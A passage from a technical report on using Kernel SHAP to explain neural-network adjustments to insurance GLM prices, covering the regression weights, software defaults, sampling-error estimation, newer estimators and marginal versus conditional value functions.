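Only one of the four Shapley axioms, the dummy axiom, requires the Kernel SHAP weights. Any weights that depend only on the size of a coalition would satisfy the other three. The constraints guarantee efficiency. Symmetry holds because two features that add the same amounts to every coalition enter the regression in the same way, so they get equal attributions. Linearity holds because the solution of a least-squares problem is a fixed weighted sum of the values v(S).

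Suppose a network has four features and adds $100 only if features 1, 2 and 3 all have certain values, so feature 4 has no effect. The only background row has none of those values. If we give every coalition the same weight, features 1, 2 and 3 get $31.25 each and feature 4 gets $6.25. If we use the Kernel SHAP weights, which are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 for coalitions of one, two and three features, the first three features get $33.33 each and feature 4 gets nothing.

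To see that the weights always work, compare two features j and k. At the minimum, the derivative of the regression's error with respect to each attribution is the same, because of the constraint on their sum. Subtracting the equation for k from the equation for j gives

φⱼ − φₖ = [p / (p − 1)] · Σ π(|T| + 1) · [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T ∪ {k})]

where the sum runs over every coalition T that contains neither j nor k. Inserting the formula for π turns the factor in front of each bracket into |T|! (p − |T| − 2)! / (p − 1)!. Subtracting Shapley's formula for k from his formula for j gives exactly the same factor. The regression therefore gets every difference between two attributions right, and the constraint gets their total right, which together determine all of them. In the worked example, the equation gives ½ · [(36 + 30) + (0 + 60)] = 63 for age minus location, and 98.50 − 35.50 is indeed 63.

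LIME uses a similar regression, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee show that the regression does not recover the Shapley values with those weights, so LIME's attributions may violate local accuracy or consistency.

Small errors in the weights are also hard to notice. ModelOriented (2025), which maintains the R package *kernelshap*, corrected a mistake in its calculation of the weights in July 2025. The effect was typically very small, and models whose interactions involve at most two features were unaffected. But a network can easily learn interactions among three or more, so anyone using the package to explain an adjustment should use version 0.9.0 or later.

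### Counting the cost

Full enumeration takes 2ᵖ coalitions × n background rows × 2 models for each input we explain. With 200 background rows, that means:

| Features | Coalitions | Predictions per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 256 | 102,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 409,600 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 104,857,600 |

A CANN or a DRN computes the baseline's prediction to make its own, so a well-written function can return both predictions from one run. This reduces the extra work of evaluating a second model.

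By default, *kernelshap* enumerates every coalition for up to eight features, and its manual advises against doing so for more than ten. That advice is sensible for routine work, but the practical limit depends on the speed of the models and the number of explanations. At a million predictions a second, the 18-feature case takes under two minutes for one policy, which is acceptable for a disputed price, but about 12 days for 10,000 policies.

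An analyst can also leave out any feature that has the same value in x and in every background row. Filling in such a feature changes nothing, so it is a dummy player. Comparing two policies that differ in six of 18 features therefore requires only 64 coalitions of one row each, or 128 predictions from the two models.

Otherwise the analyst has to sample. Mayer and Wüthrich describe the basic version, which draws coalitions at random with probabilities proportional to π and weights each draw equally in the regression. Most software improves on this by always including the coalitions with the largest weights. With 18 features, the 36 coalitions of one or 17 features hold 31% of the total weight, and the 306 coalitions of two or 16 features bring this to 47%. Software can evaluate these 342 coalitions once and use random draws for the rest. *kernelshap* always includes both groups when there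 are nine to 16 features, but only the coalitions that contain or lack a single feature when there are more than 16.

Sampling adds error to each attribution, which the analyst has to measure. *kernelshap* accepts functions that return several outputs per row, so one function can return the adjusted prediction, the baseline prediction and the difference between them. The regression then uses the same coalitions for all three. Because its solution is linear in the predictions, the attributions of the adjustment still exactly equal the adjusted model's attributions minus the baseline's, despite the sampling error. Separate runs use different random draws, so this equality is only approximate.

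### Choosing the background sample

The explanation in the worked example averages two simpler ones. We can explain the same $72 adjustment against each background row separately:

| Background | φ₀ | Age | Location | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, country, ordinary car | 0 | 65 | 71 | −64 |
| Older, city, powerful car | −60 | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rows | −30 | 98.50 | 35.50 | −32 |

The bottom row is the average of the two above it. This holds for any background sample, again by linearity, so choosing a sample means choosing which comparisons to average and how to weight them. The attribution to location is $35.50 here because it is large in one comparison and zero in the other.

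A model validator would naturally use a sample of the whole portfolio, to compare this adjustment with the network's average one. The sample should come from the policies that the question is about. If the insurer's customers have changed since it trained the model, the training data will give the average adjustment for the old portfolio. Policies that ran for only part of a year may also need less weight, and *kernelshap* has an option for weighting the background rows.

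If the sample comes from one segment, the feature that defines the segment gets an attribution of zero, as age did in the comparison with other young drivers. This zero means only that the feature cannot explain differences within the segment, and the network may still have changed prices a lot because of that feature.

With a single reference policy, φ₀ is the network's adjustment for that policy, and the attributions explain why its adjustment for this customer differs. The *kernelshap* manual suggests a single row for data with a natural "off" value, such as a blank image. Insurance data has no such value. The closest equivalent is the GLM's base class, the combination of categories to which every factor in the rating table is relative. An actuary can compare the resulting explanation with that table, although few real customers may belong to the class.

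A random sample of real policies is a safer background than an average customer or a summary made by clustering. The documentation of the Python package SHAP suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a clustered summary for larger ones. Either shortcut saves time, but as Lundberg and Lee note, replacing the unknown features by their averages gives the average prediction only if the model is linear. Linearity is a particularly bad assumption for an adjustment, which is the part of the prediction that the GLM's linear predictor missed. The *kernelshap* manual gives 50 to 500 background rows as typical.

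The R package *kernelshap* also has a default that can change, without warning, which policies the explained ones are compared with. If the user supplies no background sample, the package draws 200 rows from the inputs to be explained, or uses all of them if there are fewer than 200. It requires a separate background only when there are fewer than 50. If a user asks it to explain the 150 policies with the largest adjustments and supplies no background, it will therefore compare those policies with one another. φ₀ will be their average adjustment, and whatever they have in common will get little or no credit.

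### Treating a categorical feature as one player

Models usually receive a categorical feature, such as region, as a set of one-hot columns. Each category has its own column, which contains 1 for policies in that category and 0 for the others. Treating each column as a player in Kernel SHAP greatly increases the number of coalitions. For example, if three of 18 features have ten categories each, the model has 45 columns, and the number of coalitions rises from 262,144 to about 35 trillion.

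The attributions also become less meaningful, because the hybrid rows include policies that are in two regions at once, or in none. Consider a young driver in the South and a background row with an older driver in the North. One network adds $60 if the driver is young and the South column is 1. Another adds $60 if the driver is young, the South column is 1 and the North column is 0. The two networks give the same price to every possible customer. But they disagree about a young driver with a 1 in both columns, and Kernel SHAP asks for that prediction:

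| | Age | South column | North column |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| Second network | $20 | $20 | $20 |

Adding up the region columns afterwards does not fix this, because the second network's total for region would be $40 and the first network's would be $30. If region is a single player, its columns always change together, and the attributions are $30 for age and $30 for region in both networks.

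The simplest way to group a feature's encoded columns is to give Kernel SHAP the original features and encode them inside the prediction function. Software for the DRN already works this way. According to the *drn* page on PyPI, Python's public software index, the package's explainer takes feature values before encoding or standardisation, together with the list of categories and the transformation the model needs. The same rule applies to other columns calculated from one feature, such as age and age squared. Grouping columns does not prevent unrealistic combinations of different features, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of driving experience.

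### Software defaults and small adjustments

The most serious default is in the Python package SHAP, which since version 0.47.0 has kept only ten features in each Kernel SHAP explanation. It selects them with a lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes small coefficients to zero, then refits their attributions without the penalty and sets all the others to exactly zero. The French claims data have 18 features, so at least eight attributions would be zero whatever the network had learned.

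The attributions still add up to the adjustment, because the missing amounts are assigned to the remaining features. If a network takes $1 off the price for each of 15 features, the correct attribution is −$1 for each, or −$15 in total. With the default limit of ten, five of these features get zero and the other ten get −$1.50 each. A network could plausibly learn many small corrections like these when the GLM is already good, and the default would make the adjustment look more concentrated than it is.

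The limit also breaks the linearity that lets us subtract one explanation from another, since the software may select different features for each model. If a feature adds $3 to both models' predictions but only the baseline's explanation retains it, the subtraction gives the feature an attribution of −$3, as though the network had cancelled an effect that it actually left unchanged.

Earlier versions of the package instead applied a statistical selection criterion, and only when the run covered less than 20% of the possible coalitions. The same code can therefore set different attributions to zero after an update, so an analyst should record the version. Setting the option `l1_reg` to 0 turns the selection off. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation of another Python implementation, lists the same setting for that purpose. The R package has no such penalty.

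By default, the Python package evaluates 2p + 2,048 coalitions, each on all the background rows. This covers every coalition for up to 11 features. With 18 features, the package evaluates 2,084 coalitions, less than 1% of the total. *kernelshap* instead adds coalitions in rounds until the largest standard error is below 0.5% of the range between the highest and lowest attributions, or until 100 rounds are complete. This rule is a good reason to explain the adjustment directly. If the adjusted model's attributions range over $1,000, the software may stop with a standard error of nearly $5, which could obscure a $10 attribution for the adjustment. If the software explains the adjustment itself and those attributions range over $40, the threshold is $0.20.

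Default scales can cause larger mistakes. In R, the standard prediction function returns a GLM's predictions on the link scale unless the user asks for the response scale, whereas a neural network with an exponential output returns claims or dollars. Subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless number, which Kernel SHAP will explain without an error. The Python package's `link` option can convert an explanation of probabilities to log odds. However, it averages the probabilities before converting them, so it does not give the link-scale adjustment, and it cannot convert a negative adjustment. It is better to leave the option at its default and convert each model's prediction inside the function, before subtracting.

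The DRN package's example on PyPI sets the background fraction to 0.5, which, judging by the option's name, means half of the training rows. This takes little computation in the example, which has two features. With 10,000 training rows, 18 features and the Python package's default number of coalitions, it would require about 21 million predictions for each explanation. The example also limits the plot to the top two features, and its title refers to a 90% quantile adjustment although the code explains the mean. The example sets neither the number of coalitions nor a penalty, so anyone with more than ten features should check the installed version's defaults before concluding from a zero attribution that the network ignored a feature.

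## Measuring the sampling error

Running Kernel SHAP twice on the same policy can give different explanations, because the software may draw coalitions and background rows at random. The difference can be large enough to hide a small adjustment, so the analyst needs to measure it.

### Coalitions and background rows

Coalition error comes from fitting the regression to only some of the coalitions. This error disappears once the software has evaluated all of them, as Aanes (2026) points out in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*. Background error comes from using a limited number of rows to represent a larger portfolio, and it remains even when the regression includes every coalition.

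The DRN's simulated example has no coalition error, because its two features form only four coalitions and the software can list them all. Most analyses of the French claims data, which has 18 features, will have both kinds of error.

The regression's constraints force the attributions to add up to the adjustment, so checking the total does not detect either kind of error. If age gets $5 too much, the other features and φ₀ together get $5 too little.

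Background error is easy to calculate when the regression includes every coalition. The explanation is then an average over the background rows, so its standard error, the typical size of the error, is the standard deviation of the single-row attributions divided by √n. In the three-feature motor insurance example, the attribution to age is $65 against one background row and $132 against the other, which gives a standard deviation of $47. If attributions varied that much across the whole portfolio, the standard error would be $3.35 with 200 random rows and $1.50 with 1,000.

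Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, cite a rule of thumb that an average of random draws needs about 100 rows for a relative error of 10% and 10,000 for 1%. An attribution close to zero can have a much larger relative error. There is no background error if the analyst compares the policy with one chosen reference policy or uses every row of the portfolio.

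### A formula for the coalition error

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the coalition error approximately follows a normal distribution when the sample is large. Let M be the number of coalitions, drawn independently with probabilities proportional to the Kernel SHAP weights. Let φ̂ and φ be the estimated and exact attributions of every feature except the last, whose attribution follows from the total. Then, as M grows,

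√M · (φ̂ − φ) → N(0, J⁻¹ I J⁻¹)

where N(0, J⁻¹ I J⁻¹) is a normal distribution with mean zero and the covariance matrix in the brackets. Two matrices determine it:

J = E[z zᵀ]

I = E[e(S)² · z zᵀ]

The averages run over random coalitions S. The vector z has one entry for each feature except the last: 1 if the feature is in S and 0 if not, minus 1 if the last feature is in S. The number e(S) is the gap between the coalition's value and the sum that the exact attributions predict:

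e(S) = v(S) − φ₀ − (the sum of φⱼ over the features in S)

J depends only on the number of features, so the models affect the error only through the gaps. Without interactions, every gap is zero, and the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the attributions.

In the three-feature example, the gaps are large compared with the $72 adjustment:

| Coalition | Gap ($) | Complement | Gap ($) |
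|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −32.50 | Location, car | −33.50 |
| Location | −35.50 | Age, car | −36.50 |
| Car | 8.00 | Age, location | 7.00 |

Inserting them into the formula gives age a standard error of 43.6/√M dollars. With 100 draws, the standard errors are $4.36 for age, $4.59 for location and $2.95 for the car. Sampling is unnecessary with only six coalitions to choose from, but the same calculation works for 18 features. In that case, the analyst estimates J and I from the sampled coalitions, using φ̂ in place of φ.

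Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on a game with four players, in which a coalition's value is 1 less than the exponential of the sum of its members' coefficients. Features in a log-link GLM combine this way on the response scale. They drew 1,000 samples at each of five sizes (256, 1,024, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 coalitions) and compared the spread of the estimates with the formula's prediction. The two agreed closely even at 256 draws, and the bias was negligible. Each fourfold increase in draws halved the error.

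This was an easy test, because the game has only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and a sample of 256 usually includes each of them many times. With 18 features, the Python package's default sample covers less than 1% of the coalitions, so the approximation could be worse.

The formula also assumes that the software can draw the same coalition more than once. If it evaluates each coalition at most once, the error shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the full list. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates error by redrawing from the sampled coalitions with replacement, does not account for this, so its estimate can be substantial when the true error is zero. Aanes proposes a "symmetric" bootstrap that accounts for the share of coalitions already evaluated. In two simulations on life-expectancy data, it performed as well as or better than an existing method for samples drawn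 without replacement.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling reduces the coalition error by evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, which contains all the other features. The two gaps in each row of the table above differ by $1. Their common part, such as −$33 in the first row, has no effect on the Shapley values, but it adds noise when the software draws one coalition without the other. Pairing removes this common part and leaves a gap of $0.50. With 50 pairs, which require as many coalition evaluations as 100 single draws, the formula for paired samples gives each of the three attributions a standard error of $0.10. For age, that is about 1/44 of the error without pairing.

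Mayer and Wüthrich show that paired sampling is exact if no interaction involves more than two features. Suppose two features add an extra amount c when both are known. The interaction then contributes c to the coalition's value minus its complement's value if the coalition contains both features, 0 if it contains one, and −c if it contains neither. Each feature therefore raises this difference by c, whether or not the other is present, so a regression with one number per feature can fit it exactly. An interaction among three features contributes c if the coalition contains all three, 0 if it contains one or two, and −c if it contains none. Adding a feature then raises the difference by either c or 0, depending on how many of the others are present, so the regression cannot fit it exactly.

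When the condition holds, p − 1 suitably different coalitions and their complements are enough. For 18 features, that is 34 coalitions plus the empty and full ones, instead of all 262,144.

An exponential link breaks the condition on the response scale. In the three-feature example, the GLM's factors of 1.5, 1.25 and 1.2 on a base price of $400 create a three-way interaction of 400 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = $10, although the GLM has no interaction terms. The remaining gap of $0.50 comes from the adjustment's three-way interaction of $3.

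On the link scale, that network's adjustment has one term for young city drivers and one for powerful cars. No term involves more than two features, so paired sampling gives exact attributions. If another network learned interactions among three or more features, even its link-scale estimates would have some error.

Pairing also helps when the condition fails. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that paired Kernel SHAP always gives the same estimates as a larger regression with a term for every pair of features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has the opposite sign for the complement. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing keeps the even part from affecting the estimate.

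Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing reduces the error, but they compare a pair of coalitions with a single coalition. Evaluating a pair takes twice as much computation, so the proof alone does not show that pairing is worthwhile. The experimental evidence is stronger. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) found that pairing cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried.

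### Sampling orders instead of coalitions

Permutation SHAP adds the features one at a time in a random order and records how much each changes the value. The paired version then repeats this in reverse order. Like paired Kernel SHAP, the paired version is exact when interactions involve at most two features, and in that case it needs only one order and its reverse.

Mayer and Wüthrich prefer this version because of a property they call additive recovery. If the features fall into groups that do not interact with one another, a single order gives each group's total attribution exactly, while sampled Kernel SHAP does not. In their five-player example, the first two players do not interact with the other three. One order and its reverse gave the first player's exact value of −0.8153, while paired Kernel SHAP with 100 random draws gave −0.8593. The other three players have more complicated interactions,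 and one order was far from accurate for them, giving the fourth player 1.4810 instead of 0.5998.

Additive recovery is useful for explaining adjustments because a network may leave some features' effects unchanged. If the adjustment does not depend on a feature, Permutation SHAP gives that feature an attribution of exactly zero, since adding the feature never changes the adjustment. Sampled Kernel SHAP can give it a small nonzero attribution that is only sampling noise.

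Kernel SHAP can still be more accurate when the number of model evaluations is limited. In a ten-player test, Permutation SHAP had much smaller errors for the same number of samples, but each of its samples required 20 evaluations, while each Kernel SHAP sample, a pair of coalitions, required two. After adjusting for this difference, Mayer and Wüthrich found that Kernel SHAP did better. Permutation SHAP is therefore a good choice for checking whether the network left a feature's effect unchanged, and Kernel SHAP for estimating many interacting effects.

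Permutation SHAP also provides a quick check for interactions among three or more features. The analyst explains the adjustment with one feature order and its reverse, then repeats this with a different order. With 18 features, each explanation takes 36 coalitions. If the attributions differ while the background stays the same, there is at least one such interaction. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are none, because two orders may agree by chance.

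### Shared draws and independent runs

For a given sample of coalitions, the Kernel SHAP estimate is linear in the models' outputs. Let the matrix Z have one row for each sampled coalition, containing its vector z. Let y be the list of the coalitions' values, after subtracting φ₀ from each, and also the total to be shared, v(D) − φ₀, from those that contain the last feature. The least-squares solution is

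φ̂ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ Zᵀ y

Z depends only on which coalitions the software drew. If both models use the same coalitions and background rows, then

φ̂(A) − φ̂(B) = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ Zᵀ (y(A) − y(B)) = φ̂(Δ)

The subtracted and direct explanations therefore have the same sampling error, which depends on the gaps in the adjustment rather than on those in the two full predictions.

If the runs are independent, the variances of the two errors add. If a feature's attribution has a standard error of $10 in each model, the difference has a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ $14.14. An estimated attribution of $15 for the adjustment is then barely larger than its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$13 to $43, so the analyst could not say whether the feature raised or lowered the price.

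Sharing the draws cancels errors that affect both models in the same way. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference falls from $14.10 to $3.20. The gain is smaller in the three-feature example because the network's interaction between age and location is large. With 100 unpaired draws, the standard error for age is $7.46 in the adjusted model and $3.27 in the GLM. The standard error of the difference is $8.15 with independent runs and $4.36 with shared draws.

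### How unstable explanations have been

Early software drew much of the coalition sample at random. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) explained one prediction on data about dry beans 20 times with the same settings, using 200 coalitions and keeping four features each time. They measured agreement by dividing the number of features that appeared in every explanation by the number that appeared in at least one. The result was 0.74, where 1 would mean the same four features every time.

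They traced the instability to the choice of coalitions. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, Kernel SHAP evaluated every coalition that contained or lacked just one or two features, then drew the other 960 at random from the remaining sizes. Their version also evaluates all 910 coalitions that contain or lack exactly three features, which leaves only 50 random draws. If the budget exactly completes a group of sizes, there are no random draws and every run gives the same answer.

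A perfectly stable explanation can still be wrong. Kelodjou and colleagues compared exact SHAP values with attributions based only on coalitions that contain only one feature or all but one. The average R² was 0.98 or 0.99 on Boston housing data, but 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data, which is hardly better than giving every feature the same attribution.

More recent evidence suggests that the background sample also contributes to the sampling error. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction of a neural network five times, using the same trained model but a new random background of 100 rows each time. On one credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The dataset has ten features, so the budget of 1,024 coalitions was enough to include every possible coalition, and the background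 rows were probably the main cause of the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all the variation to the background, because they could not fully control the software's internal random draws.

The attributions changed little between runs. On two smaller datasets, the leading feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs. But a small error can change the order of features with similar attributions, so an analyst should be more careful about naming the main reason for an adjustment when the top two attributions are close.

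Choosing the background rows more carefully can reduce this error. Baniecki and colleagues use kernel thinning, an algorithm that selects a small set of real rows whose distribution closely matches the full data. This often gave the same accuracy as random sampling with one-third to one-half as many rows. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, kernel thinning reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

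Summarising the background by clustering made repeated runs agree much more closely, but it also changed the attributions. Hwang and colleagues found on the same credit data that attributions from clustered backgrounds were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background explanation as those from random rows.

### What newer estimators gain

Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large coalitions most often. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP instead chooses each size with equal probability, picks a random coalition of that size, and corrects the regression weights to match. Musco and Witter proved that the regression's misfit comes close to its minimum when the number of evaluations is only slightly more than proportional to the number of features.

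In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about 50% less squared error on average than the Python package's Kernel SHAP. On census data with 12 features and 120 evaluations, the average squared error, relative to the size of the attributions, was 0.0596 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.0104 for the package's version and 0.0042 for Leverage SHAP. Because squared error is inversely proportional to the number of draws, halving it has about the same effect as doubling the sample. Most of the improvement over basic Kernel SHAP came from pairing and from avoiding repeated coalitions, which the package already does.

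*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) processes coalitions in small batches and combines each new estimate with the previous ones. It reports time savings of up to 85% when explaining a model's overall performance. For single predictions on bicycle rental data, the method took 8.48 seconds, about a third less than Kernel SHAP's 12.62 seconds.

OddSHAP, the estimator in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, gains more by modelling interactions. It first fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions to find the most important odd-order interactions, then includes those in the regression. With about 100 evaluations per feature, its average squared errors compare with those of two other methods as follows:

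| Data | Features | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate | 15 | 0.0053 | 0.00034 | 0.0000005 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |
| Crime | 101 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

On the NHANES health survey, OddSHAP's squared error was about a tenth of Leverage SHAP's, so its typical error was about a third as large. But an earlier method that also uses boosted trees was more accurate than OddSHAP on a text model with 14 features and an image model with 16.

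*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these methods have the same main error term. Each method explicitly or implicitly uses a simple approximation of the value function. Its squared error is roughly the variance of the weighted mismatch between the approximation and the value function, divided by the number of draws. In ordinary Kernel SHAP, the approximation is the sum of the attributions, and the mismatches are the gaps e(S). Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses a pilot sample to choose both the approximation and the coalitions to draw next. They report lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations.

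These results come from explanations of ordinary predictions. The gains might be larger for adjustments, because the GLM already accounts for much of what a simple sum can describe and leaves the interactions to the network, but this needs testing. With OddSHAP and EASE, however, the choice of approximation depends on the model's outputs, so it may differ between the adjusted model and the baseline. Subtracting the two explanations would then no longer give the explanation of the adjustment, even with the same initial coalitions. Applying these methods directly to the difference between the models avoids this problem.

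### A stopping rule

Fan and colleagues use the same kind of stopping rule as *kernelshap*, but suggest limiting the largest standard error to 2.5% of the attributions' range instead of 0.5%. In the three-feature example, the attributions range from −$32 to $98.50, so these limits are $3.26 and $0.65.

Such stopping rules do not measure background error, because the background stays the same throughout the run. The rule in SIM-Shapley may also end the run too early. It divides the variance of the running estimates by the number of batches. That gives the variance of a mean of independent estimates, but each estimate here includes most of the previous one, and the method returns only the last.

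A practitioner can measure both kinds of error by repeating the whole calculation:

1. Choose a tolerance in the units of the decision. For a disputed premium, this might be $2.
2. Explain the adjustment directly ten times. Draw new background rows and new pairs of coalitions each time, and run both models on the same hybrid rows. If there are ten features or fewer, include every coalition.
3. Average the ten explanations. For each feature, divide the standard deviation of its ten attributions by √10 to get the standard error of the average.
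4. Stop if twice the largest standard error is below the tolerance. Otherwise, divide twice the standard error by the tolerance, square the result and multiply the number of runs by it. Then check again.

Suppose the least stable attribution has a standard deviation of $6 across the ten runs. Its standard error is $1.90, and twice that is $3.80, or 1.9 times the $2 tolerance. The analyst therefore needs 1.9² ≈ 3.6 times as many runs, which is about 36 in total, including the first ten. Averaging ten runs with 100 background rows each reduces the background error about as much as one run with 1,000 rows.

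The running time is easy to predict. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends timing a pilot run with 100 background rows and scaling up the result. If the full calculation would take too long, the analyst can repeat a few runs with the same background and new coalitions. If the attributions still vary nearly as much as when the background also changed, more coalitions or a better estimator should be the next improvement. If they hardly vary, more background rows will help most.

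Before claiming that one feature contributed more than another, the analyst should calculate the difference between their attributions in each run and check that the average difference is more than twice its standard error. Combining the two features' separate standard errors would not be enough, because the attributions must add up to a fixed total, which makes their errors depend on each other.

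Repeating the estimate cannot reveal an error that is the same in every run, such as one caused by a fixed list of coalitions or a clustered background. The analyst should first confirm that new runs draw new coalitions, since Hwang and colleagues found that the software's seed setting did not control which coalitions were drawn. It also helps to evaluate every coalition for a few policies, using the same background rows, and compare the result with the sampled estimate. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, the analyst should use more coalitions in each run before explaining the rest of the portfolio.

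## Handling features that depend on one another

Using more coalitions and background rows reduces sampling error, but it cannot correct an unsuitable value function. Kernel SHAP normally fills in the unknown features as though they were independent of the known ones. Features in insurance data are usually related, so some of the rows it creates are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of driving experience. Accounting for these relationships can change an attribution a great deal and sometimes reverses its sign.

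### Marginal and conditional value functions

Let h(S) be a hybrid row whose unknown features come from a random policy X. The two value functions are:

marginal: v(S) = E[Δ(h(S))]

conditional: v(S) = E[Δ(h(S)) | X has the same values as x for the features in S]

The marginal value function, which the earlier examples use, lets X be any policy in the portfolio. The conditional value function restricts X to policies that share the known values. If we know only that a driver is 20, the marginal version combines that age with the driving records of customers of all ages, while the conditional version uses only the records of other 20-year-olds.

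If the features are independent, the two are equal. If the features are dependent, the two still give the same average adjustment φ₀ and the same total Δ(x), so the choice affects only how Δ(x) − φ₀ is divided among the features.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and approximated it with the marginal one, which assumes that the features are independent. Avanzi and colleagues do the same for the DRN. They define the value function as a conditional expectation but compute it with training rows drawn without regard to the known features. They acknowledge that the independence assumption can be inappropriate, and in the preprint they see potential benefits in conditional methods. They also say that marginal draws do not fully capture the interaction between the two features. It would be more exact to say that marginal draws ignore the features' dependence, since they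 do capture interactions in the model, such as a surcharge that applies only to young city drivers.

The assumption does little harm in the DRN's simulated example. The two features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.25, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The input being explained is (0, 0). When one feature is known to be 0, the other still has a mean of 0, and its standard deviation falls only to 0.242, so both value functions should give nearly the same attributions.

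Dependence between features is more worrying in the French claims data. Based on the attributions of the DRN's adjustments, Avanzi and colleagues suggest adding a polynomial term to the GLM for the driver's age or the age of the licence. But a driver's age limits how long they can have held a licence, so some of the hybrid rows used to compute those attributions describe drivers who could not exist.

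### Hybrid rows outside the data

*Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) describes such a case in the French motor policies that Wüthrich had used to test the CANN. French drivers start at a bonus-malus level of 100, which falls by 5 for each accident-free year and rises after an accident. Reaching the lowest level, 50, takes at least ten years, and no driver under 25 in the data has reached it.

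Explaining the adjustment for a 20-year-old at level 100 nevertheless involves such drivers:

1. For the coalition in which only age is known, Kernel SHAP copies the bonus-malus levels from the background sample.
2. Some of those levels are 50, so some hybrid rows describe a 20-year-old at level 50.
3. The GLM multiplies its usual factors for age and bonus-malus. The network also returns a number, but no training row was near this combination, so nothing in the data determined what that number should be.
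4. The difference between the two predictions enters the average for the coalition, and through it the attributions.

The DRN's penalties for departing from the baseline do not solve this, because training computes them only for the inputs in the training data.

A simplified example shows how much the unsupported predictions can matter. Three networks each add $60 for young drivers at a high bonus-malus level and nothing for older drivers. They differ only in their adjustment for young drivers at a low level, who do not exist. We explain the $60 for a young driver at a high level, with an older driver at a low level as the only background row:

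| Adjustment for the impossible driver | Attribution to age | Attribution to bonus-malus |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $0 |
| $0 | $30 | $30 |
| −$100 | −$20 | $80 |

For any given real customer, all three networks produce the same price, so no test on real policies could distinguish them. But their explanations differ on which feature matters, and in the third, being young appears to lower the price.

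The conditional value function gives all three networks the same explanation, because it never uses the impossible driver. Suppose a quarter of customers are young with a high level, a quarter are older with a high level, and half are older with a low level. The average adjustment is $15. It is $60 if we know the driver is young, $30 if we know the level is high, and $60 if we know both. Age therefore gets $37.50 and bonus-malus gets $7.50.

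Richman and Wüthrich found a similar disagreement for a real 20-year-old at level 100, although they explained a network's whole prediction and not an adjustment. In claims per year, the attributions were:

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.055 | −0.009 |
| Bonus-malus level | +0.051 | +0.108 |
| Both together | +0.106 | +0.099 |

The two methods gave nearly the same joint contribution for age and bonus-malus, but the marginal version attributed all of it to bonus-malus. For an 83-year-old driver at level 62, a combination well inside the data, the two methods gave similar values of 0.031 and 0.039 for age, and 0.054 and 0.047 for bonus-malus.

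### Two correlated features

The value functions can also disagree when there is no extrapolation problem. Suppose the network's adjustment is x₂, so it does not use x₁, and let x₁ and x₂ be standardised and jointly normal with correlation ρ. We explain the input (1, 1), where the adjustment is 1.

For jointly normal features, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is ρ · x₁. The coalitions therefore have these values:

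| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | ρ |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal value function, x₁ never changes the expected adjustment, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. With the conditional one, x₁ adds ρ when we learn it first and nothing when we learn it second. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = ½ · (ρ + 0) = ρ/2

φ₂ = ½ · (1 + (1 − ρ)) = 1 − ρ/2

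At the DRN simulation's correlation of 0.25, the conditional attributions are 0.125 for the feature that the adjustment doesn't use and 0.875 for the one it does. At a correlation of 0.8, they are 0.4 and 0.6, so the unused feature gets 40% of the total attribution.

Conditional attributions can be large even when there is no adjustment. At the input (1, 0), the adjustment and both marginal attributions are 0. With ρ = 0.8, the conditional attributions are 0.4 for x₁ and −0.4 for x₂, because we expect a positive adjustment when we know only that x₁ is high, and no longer expect one once we also know x₂.

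The two value functions can give the same attributions for the adjusted model's prediction but different ones for the adjustment. Suppose the baseline model predicts x₁ and the adjusted model predicts x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1), both value functions give each feature an attribution of 1 for the adjusted prediction. But when ρ = 0.8, the conditional explanation of the baseline gives x₁ only 0.6 and x₂ 0.4, and the explanation of the adjustment gives x₁ the remaining 0.4. An analyst therefore needs to compare the two methods on the adjustments as well as on the final predictions.

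### What the model uses and what the features tell us

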